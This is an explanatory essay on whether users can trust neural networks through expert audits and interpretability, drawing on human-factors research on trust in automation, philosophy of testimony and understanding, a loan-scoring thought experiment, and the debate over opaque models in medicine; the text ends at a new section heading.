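# Trusting neural networks secondhand: what expert audits and interpretability can tell the user

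## Trust in automation, and why neural networks strain it

Trust in automation is studied in human factors research, a field between psychology and engineering that examines how people work with machines. In this field, automation means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include an autopilot, a ship's navigation system and the controller of a dairy pump. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments in the late 1980s and the 1990s to find out why people rely too much on some machines and switch off others that would have helped them.

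The standard account of trust in automation, which grew out of factories and cockpits, holds that a person can trust a machine partly because they know how it works. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, fit this account poorly because their users rarely know how they work, and even the engineers who build them know less than one might expect. Developers still know more than users do, as do outside auditors, who examine a system against stated criteria, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. Whether users can rely on what these experts know depends on what such knowledge contributes to trust.

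### What trust rests on

In *Trust in automation* (2004), John D. Lee and Katrina A. See combined several decades of research into one model. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because someone who is sure of the outcome, or who would lose nothing if the machine failed, has no need to trust it.

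Defining trust as an attitude separates it from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See adopt the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein's account, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or use one she half distrusts because she has four other jobs to do.

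In the model, trust has three bases. Performance-based trust rests on how well a system has done so far. Process-based trust rests on how the system works and whether that suits the task. Purpose-based trust rests on why designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. The nearest equivalents in trust between people are ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. According to Lee and See, process-based trust requires that the operator can understand the algorithms and that the algorithms seem capable of reaching the operator's goals in the current situation. Understanding alone is not enough, since an operator who understands a bad algorithm has good reason not to trust it.

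People learn about the three bases of trust in different ways. They learn about performance by watching, but they can watch a controller that acts on the world, such as a pump controller, only while someone is relying on it. They learn about process from training, documentation, displays of intermediate results, or inference from behaviour. They learn about purpose when somebody tells them what the designers intended. Operators who had read a written description of a machine's purpose started out with high purpose-based trust, before they had any record to judge. Earlier theorists had expected the bases to develop in a fixed order, reliability first and faith last, as they seem to in a marriage. Lee and See argue instead that the order isn't fixed and that trust grows from whatever information is available.

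Each basis of trust also supports guesses about the others. Good results suggest a sound mechanism, and someone who knows the mechanism can estimate results nobody has yet seen. Trust that rests on several bases tends to survive a shock that could quickly destroy trust resting on only one.

Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, matching what the system can do, rather than simply high. They also consider its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; someone who trusts a controller that works 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that works 99 per cent has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function (one mode of the autopilot rather than the aircraft's electronics in general) and to a particular moment (now, in this weather).

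### One operator and one pump

A simulated dairy plant shows all of this in a system simple enough for one person to understand. Muir and Moray ran their 1996 experiments on the plant, and Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk enters a vat, a pump moves it through a heater, and a valve sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on as product, hotter milk has burned and is discarded, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator sets the heater by hand, and can either type in a pump rate or switch on an automatic mode that matches the pump's rate to the rate at which milk flows in. The vat should stay near 500 litres, and the plant shuts down if the vat runs empty.

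An operator who knows that one rule can predict things she has never seen happen. A pump that matches the inflow keeps the vat at its current level, as long as the valve sends no milk back, so it will not refill a vat that has run low. She should therefore trust the automatic mode when the vat holds 500 litres, but when it holds 50 she should take over and pump more slowly than the milk arrives. If an engineer changed the rule so that the pump ran at nine tenths of the inflow, she could immediately predict that the vat would slowly fill. This is process knowledge, which means knowing the steps by which a system reaches its outputs well enough to predict what changing a step would do. It gives her trust the specificity that Lee and See ask for, because she can tell in advance when the controller will stop being adequate.

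Jieun Lee's participants learned about the plant from a detailed manual and at least eight training sessions; one needed seventeen. Lee then introduced faults in the pump and its display separately. The pump delivered the requested rate, 10 per cent too much, or an amount that varied at random around the request. The display of its rate was accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. Among the nine operators whose data Lee analysed, trust on a 100-point scale averaged about 83 with the accurate display and 75 with the randomly wrong one. Pump faults had no clear effect on overall trust, but operators pasteurised a smaller share of the milk when the pump always overdelivered than when it erred at random. The display also affected trust and the pump affected output in a second group, of engineering students.

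A study with groups of nine or ten people can easily miss an effect, so the result does not prove that operators ignored the pump's faults. It does suggest that even someone who has learned a machine's rule depends on an instrument to check whether the machine is following it, and that her trust can be misplaced at that step.

In both of Lee's dairy studies, ratings of "dependability", the questionnaire's stand-in for the process basis, predicted overall trust better than ratings of predictability or faith at almost every stage. But operators were rating how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which they could do without knowing how it worked. The evidence that people trust machines because they understand them is therefore weaker than the model's popularity suggests.

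### When trust and capability part

Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse, terms that Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when it does not merit reliance. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew them into a crash. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for many hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators refused automated controllers. One operator of a computerised plant explained the discomfort. He used to judge the boiler by its sound and the fire by its colour, but now he sat away from both and had a screen instead.

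Both errors tend to reinforce themselves. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, and John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that they checked untrusted controllers more often. A trusting operator is therefore less likely to notice the fault that ought to lower her trust. A distrustful operator switches the controller off, so she doesn't see whether it has improved. In Lee's experiments, trust and the operators' confidence in their own manual skill together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much they used three automatic controllers. Failures also affect trust more than successes do, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports from earlier experiments, so trust builds slowly and can be lost quickly.

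Process knowledge makes a faulty machine usable by showing the operator how it goes wrong. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, and that people will go on using faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much can ask for less. This knowledge matters more as automation takes over the routine work. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the human operator.

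Lee and See therefore advise designers to show the machine's past performance, reveal intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and simplify the algorithms. They accept that the most capable automation may need algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and they suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a very long calculation that consists of a great many small ones. Each small calculation, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For a unit with two inputs:

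output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is a constant that works like another weight, and f, in a common version, replaces any negative sum with zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and b is zero, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight is 0.5 instead, the unit outputs 2.5. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become inputs to the next. The units' outputs for a given input are called the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same from one use to the next.

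In a language model, the first inputs represent pieces of text, and the final outputs are probabilities, one for each piece that could come next. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Large models have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

Nobody types those weights in. They start out random, and training sets them. The network predicts the next piece of a real text, and the training program computes a loss L, a number that is large when the network gave the true next piece a low probability. Then it adjusts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

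new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over enormous amounts of text. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other programs give to its output.

The makers of a neural network design its layers, write the training program, and choose the data and what counts as an error. They do not write the rules by which the finished network decides that one loan application looks riskier than another. Whatever rules it follows came from a vast number of tiny adjustments to its weights, and the weights aren't labelled. The dairy pump's engineer had a rule and built the controller to fit it, but researchers have to work backwards from a neural network's behaviour to its rule, if a rule short enough for a person to grasp exists at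 all.

### What each basis of trust has left

Neural networks strain process-based trust the most. A developer can print out every weight and still lack process knowledge, because nobody can tell from the printout how doubling a given weight would change the loan decisions. The developer could double it and observe the result, but the operator in the dairy did not need to run such a test. Lee and See's advice to simplify is also hard to apply, since there is no written algorithm to trim, and a smaller network trained in the same way usually does worse.

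Users can still base their trust in a neural network on its performance, but with complications. Unlike the pump, which had one job, a chatbot may summarise a contract, comment on a rash and repair a spreadsheet within an hour. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next, which makes functional specificity hard to achieve. People also tend to ask chatbots for things they cannot check. And the company that runs a chatbot can replace the network without changing the product's name, so that the user's past experience is of a network they are no longer using.

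Purpose is a subtler case. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. The pump does this literally, because its designer turned the purpose into the rule. The developers of a neural network state a purpose, choose training that they hope will produce it, and then test whether it did. A user who knows exactly what the developers intended may therefore still not know what the training produced.

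### Who can see what

How much anyone can find out about a model depends on their access to it. Most people who use a chatbot have only black-box access, which means they can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs. They can still test it, for example by submitting the same loan application under two different names and comparing the answers. White-box access means access to the weights and internal activations, so a researcher can record what happens inside the network, alter it and see whether the answer changes. Developers have white-box access to their own models and may grant it to auditors. Some companies publish their models' weights, which gives white-box access to anyone with enough computing power, though few of those people could do much with it.

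Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. It imperfectly resembles what Lee and See recommended, an intermediate result in a form that people can follow. The pump rate on an accurate dairy display measures what the pump is doing, whereas a chain of thought is more output, which the network generates piece by piece in the same way as the answer. It can shape the answer, because the network takes in its own earlier text as it writes, but it isn't guaranteed to be a full or accurate record of the calculation. Some companies also show users only a summary of it.

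The user of a neural network, then, is rarely in the dairy operator's position and is unlikely to reach it. But people often form trust through others. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role, and that reputation and gossip build trust without direct contact. They also cite an experiment on alarms. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to a warning, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect, so inaccurate secondhand information changed how people behaved.

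The secondhand knowledge in that experiment was about performance, specifically how often the alarm misfired. If users cannot know how a system works, relying on someone who does is harder to justify. The case for it depends on several premises about what experts know and how laypeople can tell.

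## Holding knowledge and understanding secondhand

The case for relying on somebody else's knowledge of a neural network comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. Process-based trust rests on knowing how a system works and knowing that this way of working suits the task.
2. People who have such knowledge can pass it on.
3. Some experts have it for the network in question.
4. The user has good grounds to believe those experts.
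5. What reaches the user is specific enough to guide her reliance in the case at hand.

If all five are true, the user can hold process-based trust secondhand, by relying on another person's knowledge of how the system works.

The questions of what process-based trust requires and whether the knowledge behind it can pass from one person to another are mostly philosophical. Whether any expert has this knowledge of a given network is an empirical question. Answering it takes research on the inside of networks, ways to check the resulting explanations, and trials in which auditors look for a planted flaw. Whether the user has good grounds to believe the experts depends on how laypeople can tell good experts from bad ones, who pays the experts, and how much access they get. Whether the message is specific enough depends on what auditors can certify and how people respond to an assurance. The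 answers to these empirical questions can differ between networks and between users. For example, an expert may understand a small image classifier but not a chatbot, and a message that helps a loan officer may be useless to the applicant.

### Believing without the evidence

Most people hold most of their beliefs without having the evidence for them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave examples from his own life, such as his beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He thought such beliefs could still be rational. In his formula for their structure, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. For example, p might be the claim that a certain network works in a way that suits loan decisions,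 with A an auditor and B a loan officer.

Hardwig applies the formula to a layperson, B, who has not done the inquiry, couldn't do it, cannot judge the evidence it produced, and may not even understand that evidence. He still thinks B's belief is rational, because he finds the alternative absurd. In a complex culture, people collectively know far more that is relevant to any one person's beliefs than she could ever learn. If she were rational only when she had the evidence herself, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Thinking everything through for herself wouldn't help, since she would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

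B's reasons are odd because they don't count towards the truth of p. They show only that A knows what he is talking about. If A has evidence for p and another expert, C, has evidence against it, A's evidence weighs against C's, but B's confidence in A adds nothing to either side. One could object that an expert's word is some evidence, and Hardwig grants that the issue is delicate, but he needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

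A chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A user may defer to a journalist, who defers to an auditor, who defers to the developer's engineers, and each of them may be acting sensibly. But if the engineers do not know how the neural network reaches its outputs, no one else in the chain can learn it from them. Hardwig's reason for preferring experts also depends on a condition, stated in a footnote, that sustained inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. It plainly is for lung cancer. The premise about experts' knowledge takes for granted that it is also effective for finding out how a large network works.

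Hardwig also says when a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert. She can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are good. She may reasonably doubt an expert who has a stake in the outcome, covers for colleagues, or gives in to pressure from the field. Such doubts should weigh more with her than with the expert's peers, who can test his arguments and will find their faults. So a company's interest in selling its model gives a customer more reason to hesitate than it gives a researcher who can rerun the company's tests. When experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, Hardwig thinks she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some basis other than reason.

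The argument does not require A to be one person. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Its authors and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data. Five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves readers to conclude either that a person can know something vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that the community knows it and no individual does.

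A company's knowledge of its own model may be spread out in a similar way, with one team familiar with the training data, another with the test results and a third with some of the internal computations. The company might then understand its model even though nobody who works there does. But the physicists had a method for combining their pieces into one measurement. A group has process knowledge of a network only if its members can combine what they know to predict what would happen if a step changed.

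### How much the user has to know

By Hardwig's argument, a user is entitled to believe that a network works in a suitable way if a competent expert has found that it does. Whether this belief gives her process-based trust depends on how we read the premise about what such trust rests on. On an undemanding reading, she only needs to know that the process is suitable, while on a demanding one she needs to know what the process is, well enough to predict what it will do.

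The literature on automation gives the undemanding reading some support. Someone can believe that an algorithm suits her task without having seen it, just as she can trust a colleague's integrity, the human counterpart of process, without being able to reconstruct his reasoning. Lee and See also think trust is useful precisely when complete understanding is impractical, so it would be strange to require complete understanding before trust.

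But merely believing that a process is suitable cannot give trust the specificity that Lee and See want, because that belief is the same on every occasion. If the dairy operator had known only that the pump's rule was a good one, she would have left the automatic mode on when the vat ran low. The undemanding reading makes secondhand process-based trust easy to get, but it leaves out what made process knowledge useful. The demanding reading still does not require complete understanding, since the operator knew one rule and could have known very little about the motor.

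### Whether understanding passes by telling

Philosophers use the word "understanding" for something close to process knowledge. Stephen Grimm describes grasping how a system works as being able to anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others. Several philosophers hold that this ability, unlike ordinary knowledge, can't be passed on by testimony (telling someone something). If they are right, the premise that experts can pass on what they know holds for facts about a network but not for process knowledge.

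Boyd (2017) collects their arguments in *Testifying Understanding* and then replies to them. Duncan Pritchard imagines a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy believes him and now knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

In *Understanding Why*, which Boyd quotes, Alison Hills holds that someone who understands that p is the case because of q has several abilities. They can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer p from q and, given p, name q as the reason. They can also draw both inferences in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. The boy can repeat "faulty wiring", but he lacks these abilities and could not say whether the frayed cord on the neighbour's lamp is dangerous.

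This leads to the best argument that understanding can't be passed on. Telling someone something gives her statements, but understanding involves an ability, which she has to develop herself. Linda Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand, but thinks the student must do the mental work herself. Knowledge, however, can be passed on by telling. A tourist in Chicago who asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower learns where it is, and most of the credit belongs to the passer-by.

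Boyd agrees that understanding involves a grasp of connections and that a speaker can't pass this grasp on to a hearer. But he points out that gaining knowledge from testimony also requires something of the hearer, who must make sense of the words, have the relevant concepts, and take the speaker to be trustworthy. Nobody concludes from this that testimony only puts her in a position to gain knowledge. Some explanations are also so easy that making sense of them is enough to grasp the connections. Someone who hears that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play as soon as she follows the sentence.

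How easy an explanation is to understand depends on who hears it. Boyd imagines a boxer with years of experience against right-handed opponents. Someone tells her that beating a left-hander is much the same, except that she must counter the left instead of the right, and she fits this into connections she already grasps. A beginner could hear the same sentence and box no better. Boyd accepts that novices do not come to understand a large subject such as quantum mechanics from an expert in this way. Federica Malfatti, in *On Understanding and Testimony*, finds his argument very convincing for cases where understanding comes easily to the hearer.

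Both sides can agree that the experienced boxer ends up with the ability and that the boy does not. They disagree about whether being told gave her the understanding or only supplied the last piece of something she had built over years of training. This matters to a theory of understanding, but hardly at all to a user deciding whether to rely on a machine, who needs the ability however she came by it. For the user's purposes, testimony can pass on process knowledge if the explanation is easy for her to follow, given what she already knows.

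That condition is hard to meet for neural networks. A loan officer who hears that a network gives a lot of weight to years in the current job can connect this to what she knows about lending. A list of the computations that produce a score would leave her in the same position as the boy with the wiring. Someone has to translate, and reducing a calculation with billions of weights to a sentence about job tenure leaves a lot out. A shorter, more familiar explanation is easier for the user to understand, but there is also more reason to ask whether it is still true of the network. A simplification need not harm her if it is right about the cases in which she would act on it. The operator's rule for the pump also left things out, but it came from the pump's designer, whereas an expert who sums up a network in one sentence is offering a hypothesis about it.

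Published explanations are also one-way communication. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes testimony to which the hearer mainly defers from testimony in which the hearer and speaker cooperate, and argues that the cooperative kind can give moral understanding. The dairy operators had training sessions, but most users of a network get a document at best, and cannot ask its writers what would happen to an applicant with two part-time jobs.

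### Three loan officers

One way to tell what kind of trust a user has is to ask whether her reliance would change in the right way if the process changed while the track record stayed the same.

Suppose a credit union in a town with a paper mill uses a network to score loan applications. The developer tested the network on 1,000 past borrowers, and it misjudged 80. All the mill workers among the 1,000 had been at the mill for more than ten years, and nobody who worked elsewhere had kept a job that long. The network gives good scores to people who have spent a long time in their present job. Then the developer retrains it, and the new version gives good scores to people who work at the mill.

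The two versions give the same results for all 1,000 past borrowers, including the 80 mistakes. They differ only on new applicants. The old version gives a good score to a baker with fifteen years in the same bakery and a poor one to a recruit in his first month at the mill. The new version does the opposite. If long service is what makes people likely to repay, a loan officer should accept both scores from the old version and overrule both from the new one.

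Three loan officers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each get a different kind of message about the network. After the retraining, each gets an updated message of the same kind. The test would be unfair without these updates, since even the dairy operator could not respond to a change in the pump's rule if nobody reported it and no instrument showed it.

Ada hears only that experts have looked inside the network and approve of it. If they examine the new version and approve again, she hears the same thing and turns the baker down. If they withdraw their approval, she stops using the scores, even for long-serving mill workers, whom the network still scores as well as before. Because her reliance depends on the experts' verdict, her trust is in the experts. Hardwig would call this trust rational, and it protects her against any change the experts consider disqualifying. But it can be fragile. Lee and See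 warn that trust based on a role or category may collapse when circumstances stop being normal, and cite an experiment in which trust fell substantially after the removal of binding contracts that had defined people's roles.

Ben hears only the error rate, which is 8 per cent both before and after the retraining. He changes nothing, and his trust is performance-based. A more detailed record would not help him, because the two versions gave every past borrower the same score. Even if the developer broke the errors down by trade, age or income, the two versions would match in every row. Ben may not discover the difference from experience either, because if the credit union turns the baker down, nobody learns that she would have repaid.

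Cleo hears which cues the network uses and where they fail. At first she hears that it favours long service in the present job, and so marks down people who have just left one steady job for a better one. After the retraining, she hears that it favours mill workers, and so misjudges both steady workers elsewhere and the mill's new recruits. She now overrules the score for the baker and examines the recruit's case more closely. Of the three, only Cleo changes how much she relies on the network in the right way, and her trust is process-based.

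She also has most of the abilities on Hills's list. From the first message, she could work out that the network would undervalue a teacher who changed schools last month, although nobody had mentioned teachers. She is less able to reason from a decision back to its cause. If the network turns down an application, she cannot be sure that the cue she knows about was the reason, because there may be others that the experts did not find or did not mention. She understands part of the network, but she cannot tell from the message how large a part.

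If Cleo had heard only that the network does badly with certain groups, and not about the cue, she would have had a more detailed version of Ben's error rate and no basis for judging applicants outside those groups.

Like Ada, she believes the message because she trusts the people who sent it. Her trust is therefore process-based in content but justified by the experts, which gives it weaknesses that the dairy operator's trust did not have. If the developer retrains the network and nobody tells her, she will keep correcting for a fault that no longer exists and miss the one that replaced it. If the experts were wrong about the cue, she will overrule good scores while feeling well informed. Experiments on whether people mistake others' understanding for their own are relevant to how often this would happen.

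Ada could pass this test without knowing what cues the network uses, though. Suppose the experts send her a more careful approval, which covers the old version for everyone in a steady job and the new one only for long-time mill workers. She would then treat the baker correctly under both versions. The experts know the process and work out its consequences, and she follows their instructions. One could call this a minimal kind of secondhand process-based trust, since her reliance does change with the process. But it works only for cases the experts foresaw. If their instructions don't cover an applicant who works mornings at the mill and evenings at the bakery, Ada has nothing to go on, while Cleo could at least make a sensible guess about how the network will treat him. Ada's instructions might be enough for a credit union that sees the same few kinds of applicant every year, but someone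 who uses a chatbot for whatever comes up that day would soon ask for something the experts had not considered.

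## Accepting accuracy without explanation: the argument from medicine

Cleo's trust depends on some expert knowing which cues the network uses. If no expert knows, a user can still have a figure for how often the network is right, as Ben did, and that may be enough. Whether it is enough has been especially contentious in medicine, where doctors have long prescribed treatments that nobody could explain.

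### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used those treatments to defend opaque models. He was answering a demand that the computer scientist William Swartout had made in 1983. A doctor who consults a human expert may ask whether the expert took some finding into account, and she expects an answer that rests on sound medical principles. Swartout thought a consulting program should meet the same standard. London's argument against making this a general requirement has four premises:

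1. Doctors may rely on a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows, if careful tests have shown that it works.
2. In medicine, tests of whether a treatment works are often more reliable than theories about why it works.
3. Researchers can test an opaque model's accuracy at a specific task, and compare it with the alternatives.
4. Relying on a less accurate model, or a less accurate doctor, puts patients at risk.

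He concludes that doctors may rely on an opaque model for tasks where tests have shown it to be the best option. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

Aspirin and lithium support the claim that doctors may rely on tests alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain how it works. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will carry its load. He thinks it's reasonable to expect explanations from engineers, but that doctors know too little about the causes in their field to meet the same standard.

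Medical theories also have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because the people taking them, who were already at high risk of lung cancer, had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

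London adds that a program is easier to test than a doctor. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in a trial, so doctors have to judge how age or a second illness will change a treatment's effect. These judgments come from the doctor's brain, which is also a neural network, and other people can't inspect it.

The argument comes with conditions. London wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks, much as drugs are approved for specific uses. Developers should test a model on several datasets, look for circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down, and run trials that compare it with standard care and measure patients' health. The model should also be monitored after hospitals adopt it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of opaque models, but treats the drug analogy as the best objection to its own advice.

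### Whose knowledge the doctor relies on

A doctor who prescribes lithium because of trials is relying on other people's evidence, as Hardwig described. She accepts that lithium helps patients like hers because of what happened to the patients in the trials. Nobody in the chain has to know how lithium works. If London is right, a user of a neural network may likewise hold performance-based trust secondhand. His argument doesn't give the user grounds for process-based trust, but it suggests that she can often manage without it.

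Accepting a network because it tested as accurate removes the need for an expert who understands it. The user still needs good grounds to believe the testers, and what they tell her has to be specific enough to guide her. The testers also need a different kind of expertise, because they have to know which patients the test left out and whether the outcome they measured is the one the doctor cares about.

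London's conditions would have helped Ben more than the error rate did. The 1,000 past borrowers in the test included nobody with long service outside the mill. If the developer had reported this and limited the network to applicants like those in the test, Ben would not have used its score for the baker. He would have avoided the mistake without knowing the network's cues, although he would have had to judge many more applicants himself. But the developer would first have had to realise that length of service mattered. The borrowers in the test also differed from new applicants in more ways than anyone could list.

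### The asthma rule

Both sides of the debate often cite a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

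The researchers also tried a system that produces readable rules, and it learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

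The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern as the readable rule, which ranked asthma patients as lower risk, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern. They still chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not tell what else a network had learned. For example, if doctors had also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Later accounts, including London's, say that the neural network ranked asthma patients as lower risk, but the researchers had only inferred this from the rule.

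In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a risk score, which it then converts into a probability of death:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve for one of 46 features, and each g covers one of ten pairs of features. An expert can look at the asthma term, see that it lowers the score, and set it to zero or redraw it. This is process knowledge, since she can tell what the change will do before she makes it. Readability did not reduce accuracy in this case. On the same measure as before, the model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

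As with asthma, the model gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In an AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team says it believes the 1990s network had learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

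London and Caruana partly agree about the asthma model. London calls its prediction "actuarially correct", and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. But they draw different lessons from it. London thinks that the researchers needed to understand their data. The records showed who died after normal care, not who would have died without it, so no one should have used the model to predict that without separate tests. He also worries that readable models encourage people to mistake associations for causes.

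But the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule would have improved the model's score. A trial in which the model's predictions decided who went home could have exposed the mistake, but it would have put patients with asthma at risk. London does ask for trials of this kind, so someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to enter one. In the 1990s, the readable rule alerted the researchers, but only because someone knew how hospitals treated people with asthma.

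London's argument is therefore strongest when the correct answer does not depend on what the doctor does next. For example, a photograph of an eye either shows signs of diabetic damage or doesn't, and testers can compare the model's answer with a specialist's. But a pneumonia patient's survival depends partly on the treatment that the prediction is supposed to guide.

### The same model in another hospital

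A trial also covers a particular group of patients in a particular place. Suppose a model is right for 96 per cent of most patients but only 70 per cent of a certain subgroup. If s is the subgroup's share of all patients, then:

overall accuracy = 96 × (1 − s) + 70 × s = 96 − 26s

The model is right 94.7 per cent of the time in a hospital where the subgroup makes up 5 per cent of patients, but 88.2 per cent of the time in one where it makes up 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients, it would misjudge 53 at the first hospital and 118 at the second. A doctor at the second hospital who has read only the first hospital's result will expect fewer than half the errors she gets. Doctors at the first hospital also can't tell from the 94.7 per cent figure that the model misjudges almost one in three patients in the subgroup.

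Other medical technology can also fail on patients unlike those it was tested on, so this problem doesn't defeat the analogy with drugs. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Researchers had tested them mainly on white people, and the devices often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

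Models may transfer to new settings less reliably than drugs, however. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, includes the reply that people often expect a drug's effects to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. One reason is that a model depends on how a hospital records things. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of zero, apparently because staff entered zero when the rate was normal or unmeasured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered the true rate of 80 for a healthy heart, the model would have had no training patients with a similar recorded rate.

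Theunissen and Browning describe a similar problem with a Google system that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs. It was about 90 per cent accurate on well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many of the images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system did much worse on these or could not read them at all. It became a burden to the nurses who were supposed to use it.

The tests on several datasets that London asks for would catch some of these failures. If the testers reported 96 and 70 per cent separately, the doctor at the second hospital could work out her own expected accuracy and check the model's answers for the subgroup more carefully. But the testers can report them separately only if they already suspect that the subgroup is different and have enough patients from it for a reliable estimate. Knowing how the model works would help them choose which groups to examine.

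### What a mechanism is good for

Knowing a drug's mechanism can guide doctors in cases that no trial has covered. In 1971, John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. This helped explain why aspirin both relieves pain and irritates the stomach, and it gave doctors reason to expect similar side effects from other drugs that act the same way. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), which defends reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, extends the point to algorithms. It warns that a black box may fail when doctors use it on a different population, and that nobody may notice until it has harmed someone. It also argues that researchers often choose black boxes because they are quicker to train and easier to validate, even though a readable solution may exist.

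London could reply that doctors performed radical mastectomies because of mistaken beliefs about mechanisms. That is a good reason to test a theory's predictions, but a theory can still be useful when no test exists. A doctor whose patient differs from everyone in the trial has to guess, and knowing a well-supported mechanism can improve her guess.

The comparison with drugs also conflates the mechanism of the disease with that of the model. London discusses a system that treated a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient was more likely to return to hospital. He points out that knowing this doesn't tell a doctor how to prevent the patient's return, because nobody knows how the test result relates to the causes of readmission. That is right, but a doctor may also want to know when to rely on the system. If her hospital rarely orders cocaine tests, or has begun to order them for everyone,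 a negative result may not predict readmission as it did in the training data. Knowing how the model works can help her judge this, even if it teaches her nothing about the disease.

### Models that change and patients who change

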